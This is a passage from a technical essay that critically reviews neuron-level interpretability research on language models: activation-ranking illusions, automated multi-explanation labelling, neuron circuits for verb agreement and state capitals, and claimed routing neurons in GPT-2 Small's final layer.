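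Ranking activations by strength can create the illusion that a neuron has a single meaning, even without any unusual geometry. Suppose a neuron always reaches 3 on a German trigram and 2.5 on a code phrase, and each occurs 1,000 times in a collection. The 20 strongest activations will all be on the trigram, even though the code phrase accounts for half of the strong activations. In a collection of code alone, the top 20 will all be on the code phrase.

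A context neuron can create this problem too. If a target neuron responds equally to the trigram and the code phrase, and a German neuron adds 2 to its input in German text, the trigram will fill the list. The target would then look monosemantic, though it still responds to the code phrase outside German text.

Weak activations can also mean something different from strong ones, as with the OLMo neuron that promotes "again". A better sample would therefore include several levels of activation and take examples separately from each kind of text.

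*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, and these neurons are likely to behave more consistently than neurons in general. Its prompts come from the Pile, and the strongest examples in each set came from at least two parts of that dataset. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron peaks only in certain contexts, such as natural language, and it leaves weaker activations to future work. Two parts of the Pile may also be quite similar. For example, patents and Wikipedia articles are more like each other than like program code.

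Average effects have the same weakness, as the forum note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* points out. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.2 on German text and lowers it by 0.02 on other text. If half the text is German, removing the neuron raises the average loss by 0.09. If only 5% is German, removing it lowers the average loss by 0.009, so the neuron looks slightly harmful. Ablation results should therefore be broken down by kind of text, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the French neuron.

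### Several explanations for one neuron

If one label cannot describe a polysemantic neuron, several might. *NeuronScope* automates this with other language models. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and drafts broad explanations.
2. It splits these into single conditions, such as "activates when a line begins with a comment".
3. A clustering program groups conditions with similar wording and keeps one from each group.
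4. GPT-4o rewrites each of these up to five times, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron.

To score an explanation, a separate model reads it along with new text and predicts the neuron's activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. The researchers applied this to 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. The ranges below are across layers:

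| Model | Explanations per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting helped in every layer, but the explanations still miss much of the variation in neurons' activations. An explanation with a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only 25% of the variance in a neuron's activations, and the best layer's average of 0.66 corresponds to about 44%.

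The main comparison also does not test whether splitting helps, because both versions split each neuron in the same way and differ only in the rewriting. Testing this would require scoring a single rewritten explanation against the whole set on the same text.

The number of explanations is also an unreliable count of meanings. The program groups sentences about the neuron rather than the passages that activate it, so it can count one meaning several times and drop another. Llama neuron 8893 in layer 5, for example, ended up with six explanations, all about program code, and three of them concern comments or the "#" symbol that introduces them. The first draft had also described a strong response to words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", the meaning least like the others, but none of the six final explanations mentions it.

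The 200 neurons in each layer were also the most frequently active, and they may have more meanings than a typical neuron. Because the explanations start from strong activations, they can miss what weaker activations indicate.

Even a perfect set of explanations for a neuron would only list what its activation could mean. Choosing the right explanation for a particular activation requires information about the text, as in the table for German and code. It would be useful to record how often each explanation applies in each kind of text, so that each one has a probability.

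### Reading neurons within one task

A researcher who studies a single task knows a lot about the context. Arora and colleagues studied verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and explained it about as compactly with neurons as with sparse-autoencoder features. They found that about 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons are enough to control whether it gives a higher probability to a singular or a plural verb.

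They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how far the right verb form's score was ahead of the wrong one's. To test a set of neurons, they held all the others at their average activations and calculated:

faithfulness = (lead with only the set intact − lead with all at average) / (normal lead − lead with all at average)

If the normal lead is 4, the lead with every neuron at its average is 0, and the lead with only the chosen set intact is 3.8, then faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, holding the chosen set at its average and leaving the rest intact. If the set contains every neuron that matters, this should remove the lead.

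Two choices made the neurons look better than in earlier work. The first was to use the activations of the neurons themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Other researchers had often used the entries of the MLP's output vector, which mix the contributions of many neurons. The second was to rank neurons with a different method, which treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier for a given sentence. This closed the remaining gap.

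The ranking also explains why context neurons may not appear in such a circuit. With paired sentences, a neuron's score is:

score = (activation on original − activation on changed version) × effect of the activation on the lead

A neuron that tracks English would be about equally active on "The parents" and "The parent", so its score would be close to 0 even if the circuit could not work without it. Holding the neuron at its average over similar sentences would not reveal the dependence either, because its activation would stay at its usual level. The 100 neurons therefore explain what distinguishes singular from plural in these sentences when the context is fixed. Testing whether the circuit depends on a context neuron would require setting that neuron to its average on a different kind of text, as Quirke and colleagues did with the German neuron.

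A fixed context also makes polysemantic neurons easier to understand. If an experiment uses only sentences about parents, athletes and secretaries, a neuron that also responds to chemical formulas will never be activated by one, so its activations in the experiment can have a single clear interpretation.

A second experiment by Arora and colleagues shows this with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method picked out 257 neurons for this question. They selected 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including groups for Dallas, Texas and saying "Austin". One neuron in the Dallas group has a general description that is mainly about Houston, and one in the "Austin" group is described in terms of words ending in "un". Both neurons help to answer the question about Dallas, but when the first one fires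 in other text, it is more likely to indicate Houston than Dallas.

The researchers tested the groups by scaling their activations. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of the 50 questions in their dataset, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. That neuron's automatic description is the word "is" in statements about state capitals, so it too has a fairly specific context.

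### The case for learned features

Sparse autoencoders aim for features that have one meaning across all text, which a circuit for one task does not provide. This matters when monitoring a model in ordinary use, because the monitor doesn't know in advance what the next passage will be about. A monitor that used the Houston neuron to detect Dallas would be unreliable, even if the neuron works well in the capitals task.

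A circuit with few units can also be hard for people to follow. The Dallas diagram shows only 23 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose those 23 partly for how meaningful their descriptions were. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections is a bigger problem. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in the verb task, they needed about 100,000 connections to recover over 80% of the behaviour. Some of these connections may be weak or of little use to the model, but the result does not show which ones. The comparison in Llama also used only one family of ready-made autoencoders, and better ones might give smaller circuits.

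Arora and colleagues have several objections to learned features. An autoencoder reproduces the model's activations imperfectly, and nobody can interpret the part it misses. It may split one feature into several narrower ones, or let a narrow feature absorb part of a broader one. For example, a feature for cities may not activate on Dallas because a Dallas feature activates instead. Training autoencoders for many checkpoints of the same model also takes a lot of compute. Since Bolukbasi and colleagues found their illusion in linear combinations too, a learned feature needs the same broad testing as a neuron.

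Neurons seem better than learned features for measuring whether one neuron shifts another, because the shift can be calculated from the model's own weights and activations, without an approximating network. It is harder to find out what the shifted neuron responds to across all text. Learned features could help with that, for example by showing which features feed into the neuron in German and which in code.

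### Routing in GPT-2 Small's last layer

A pattern of activity among neurons can look like one neuron controlling others. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) describes 27 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small as a "routing program" that determines whether the layer should intervene in a prediction. The single-author preprint bases this on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles.

The central neuron, 2123, which Balogh calls the exception indicator, is strongly active on about 11% of tokens. Seven "consensus" neurons are active on most tokens, and Balogh associates each with a property of ordinary text, such as being in the middle of a clause. The other 19 fire alongside neuron 2123. Four of these and neuron 2123 form a "core" that promotes common words such as "the" and "and". Ten mostly suppress wrong candidates, and five respond to boundaries such as the end of a paragraph.

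The pattern comes from an earlier paper, Balogh's *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026). Neuron 2123 fired on 94.7% of tokens when none of the seven consensus neurons fired, but on only 0.5% when all seven did. Balogh compared this with 1,000 random sets of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active one, and none showed as large a change. The eight neurons are therefore unusual, but Balogh had chosen them because their activity differs most between tokens that the layer processes almost linearly and tokens that it doesn't. They were therefore likely to show a larger change than random sets.

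Some of the other figures sound stronger than they are. Neuron 2123 and consensus neuron 2 are "95.7% mutually exclusive", which means that both fire on only 4.3% of the tokens where at least one does. But two independent neurons with the same firing rates would be about 89% exclusive, because a rare neuron and a common one seldom fire together anyway. It is more informative that neuron 2123 and consensus neuron 2 fire together on 18,259 of 500,000 tokens, compared with about 44,200 expected by chance.

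The joint activity must come from the neurons' inputs. The neurons are all in the same layer, so the consensus neurons cannot switch neuron 2123 off, and neuron 2123 cannot switch on the other 19. Because this is the last layer, its output goes only to the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, and no other neuron receives it, even at later tokens. If neuron 2123's input vector points roughly away from those of the consensus neurons, the same change in the residual stream will raise its pre-activation and lower theirs. Any real switch would have to be in the attention heads or the earlier MLP layers, and neither paper traces it.

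Balogh's own tests support this reading. Setting neuron 2123 to 0 changed the model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by less than 0.1%, and so did forcing it on when the consensus neurons were active. He concludes that the neuron is "diagnostic, not causal". His if/else summary therefore describes which neurons tend to be active together.

The layer as a whole clearly does matter. Removing its output raised perplexity by 43.3% on tokens where no consensus neuron fired and by 10.1% where all seven did. The consensus neurons are thus good indicators of how much the model needs this layer, but this test removed all 3,072 neurons and does not show that the named ones are responsible. *Darkness Visible* removes them in groups:

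| Group removed | Neurons | Share of output size when neuron 2123 is strongly active | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
| Those that push down wrong candidates | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Boundary neurons | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |
| All three groups | 20 | not reported | +2.1% |

The core writes the largest vectors but has little effect on the loss, so the size of a neuron's activation or output is a poor guide to its importance. Removing each group separately raises the loss by a total of 1.2%, while removing all 20 neurons together raises it by 2.1%, which suggests that the groups partly compensate for one another.

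Neuron 2123 also shows that what a neuron's activation indicates can differ from its effect on the prediction. Its activation indicates roughly the opposite of what the consensus neurons' activations indicate. But its output vector has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with their average output vector, so when it fires, it pushes the prediction in much the same direction as they do.

Earlier researchers thought certain neurons stored facts because changing them strongly affected the answer to a factual prompt. In another test, Balogh applied a similar method to 20 prompts and found many of the same neurons regardless of the fact. When he set the top 20 neurons for each prompt to 0, the probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average. At least in this layer, these neurons influence factual answers but don't store the facts.

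Balogh also claims that the layer does harm when most of the consensus neurons are active, because it then lowers the average probability of the correct token, by 2 percentage points when all seven are active. But the earlier paper's perplexity figures show that removing the layer from the same kinds of tokens makes the loss worse. Both findings can be true because the loss heavily penalises very low probabilities. Suppose the layer changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 90% and 1% to 80% and 5%. The average probability falls from 45.5% to 42.5%, but the average loss improves from 2.36 to 1.61. The entropy neurons in this layer, which reduce the model's confidence, could contribute to this pattern. Skipping the layer on these tokens, as he suggests, would probably make predictions worse by the usual measure.

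He comes closest to discussing polysemanticity in the earlier paper, where he suggests that the consensus neurons disagree when a word could have several meanings, and that the layer then resolves the ambiguity. His evidence is that neuron 2123 often fires on words such as "a", "to" and "of", which have many uses. But these are also among the most common words in English, and he did not compare different uses of the same word. A later test found no difference in neuron 2123's response to sentences that readers often misparse, such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle", but this test concerned sentence structure, not word meaning.

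The two papers also report different rates of activity for neuron 2123 in the same model and the same collection of text. Its activation is above 1 on 6.2% of tokens in the earlier paper and 11.3% in the later one. In the later paper's test of which neurons fire together, most of the named neurons fire almost exactly as often when neuron 2123 is active as they do overall. That test uses a much looser definition of "active", which neuron 2123 meets on 70.9% of tokens, so it gives little evidence about the tokens where the neuron is strongly active. Someone would have to repeat the test with the stricter threshold to show that the three groups belong to a separate path.

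Balogh did not find the pattern in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but he looked in layer 11, which is near the middle of Medium's 24 layers and in the first third of Large's 36. In Medium he checked neuron 2123, but neurons with the same number in different models do not correspond to each other. *Darkness Visible* predicts a similar pattern in the last layer of these models but does not test this.
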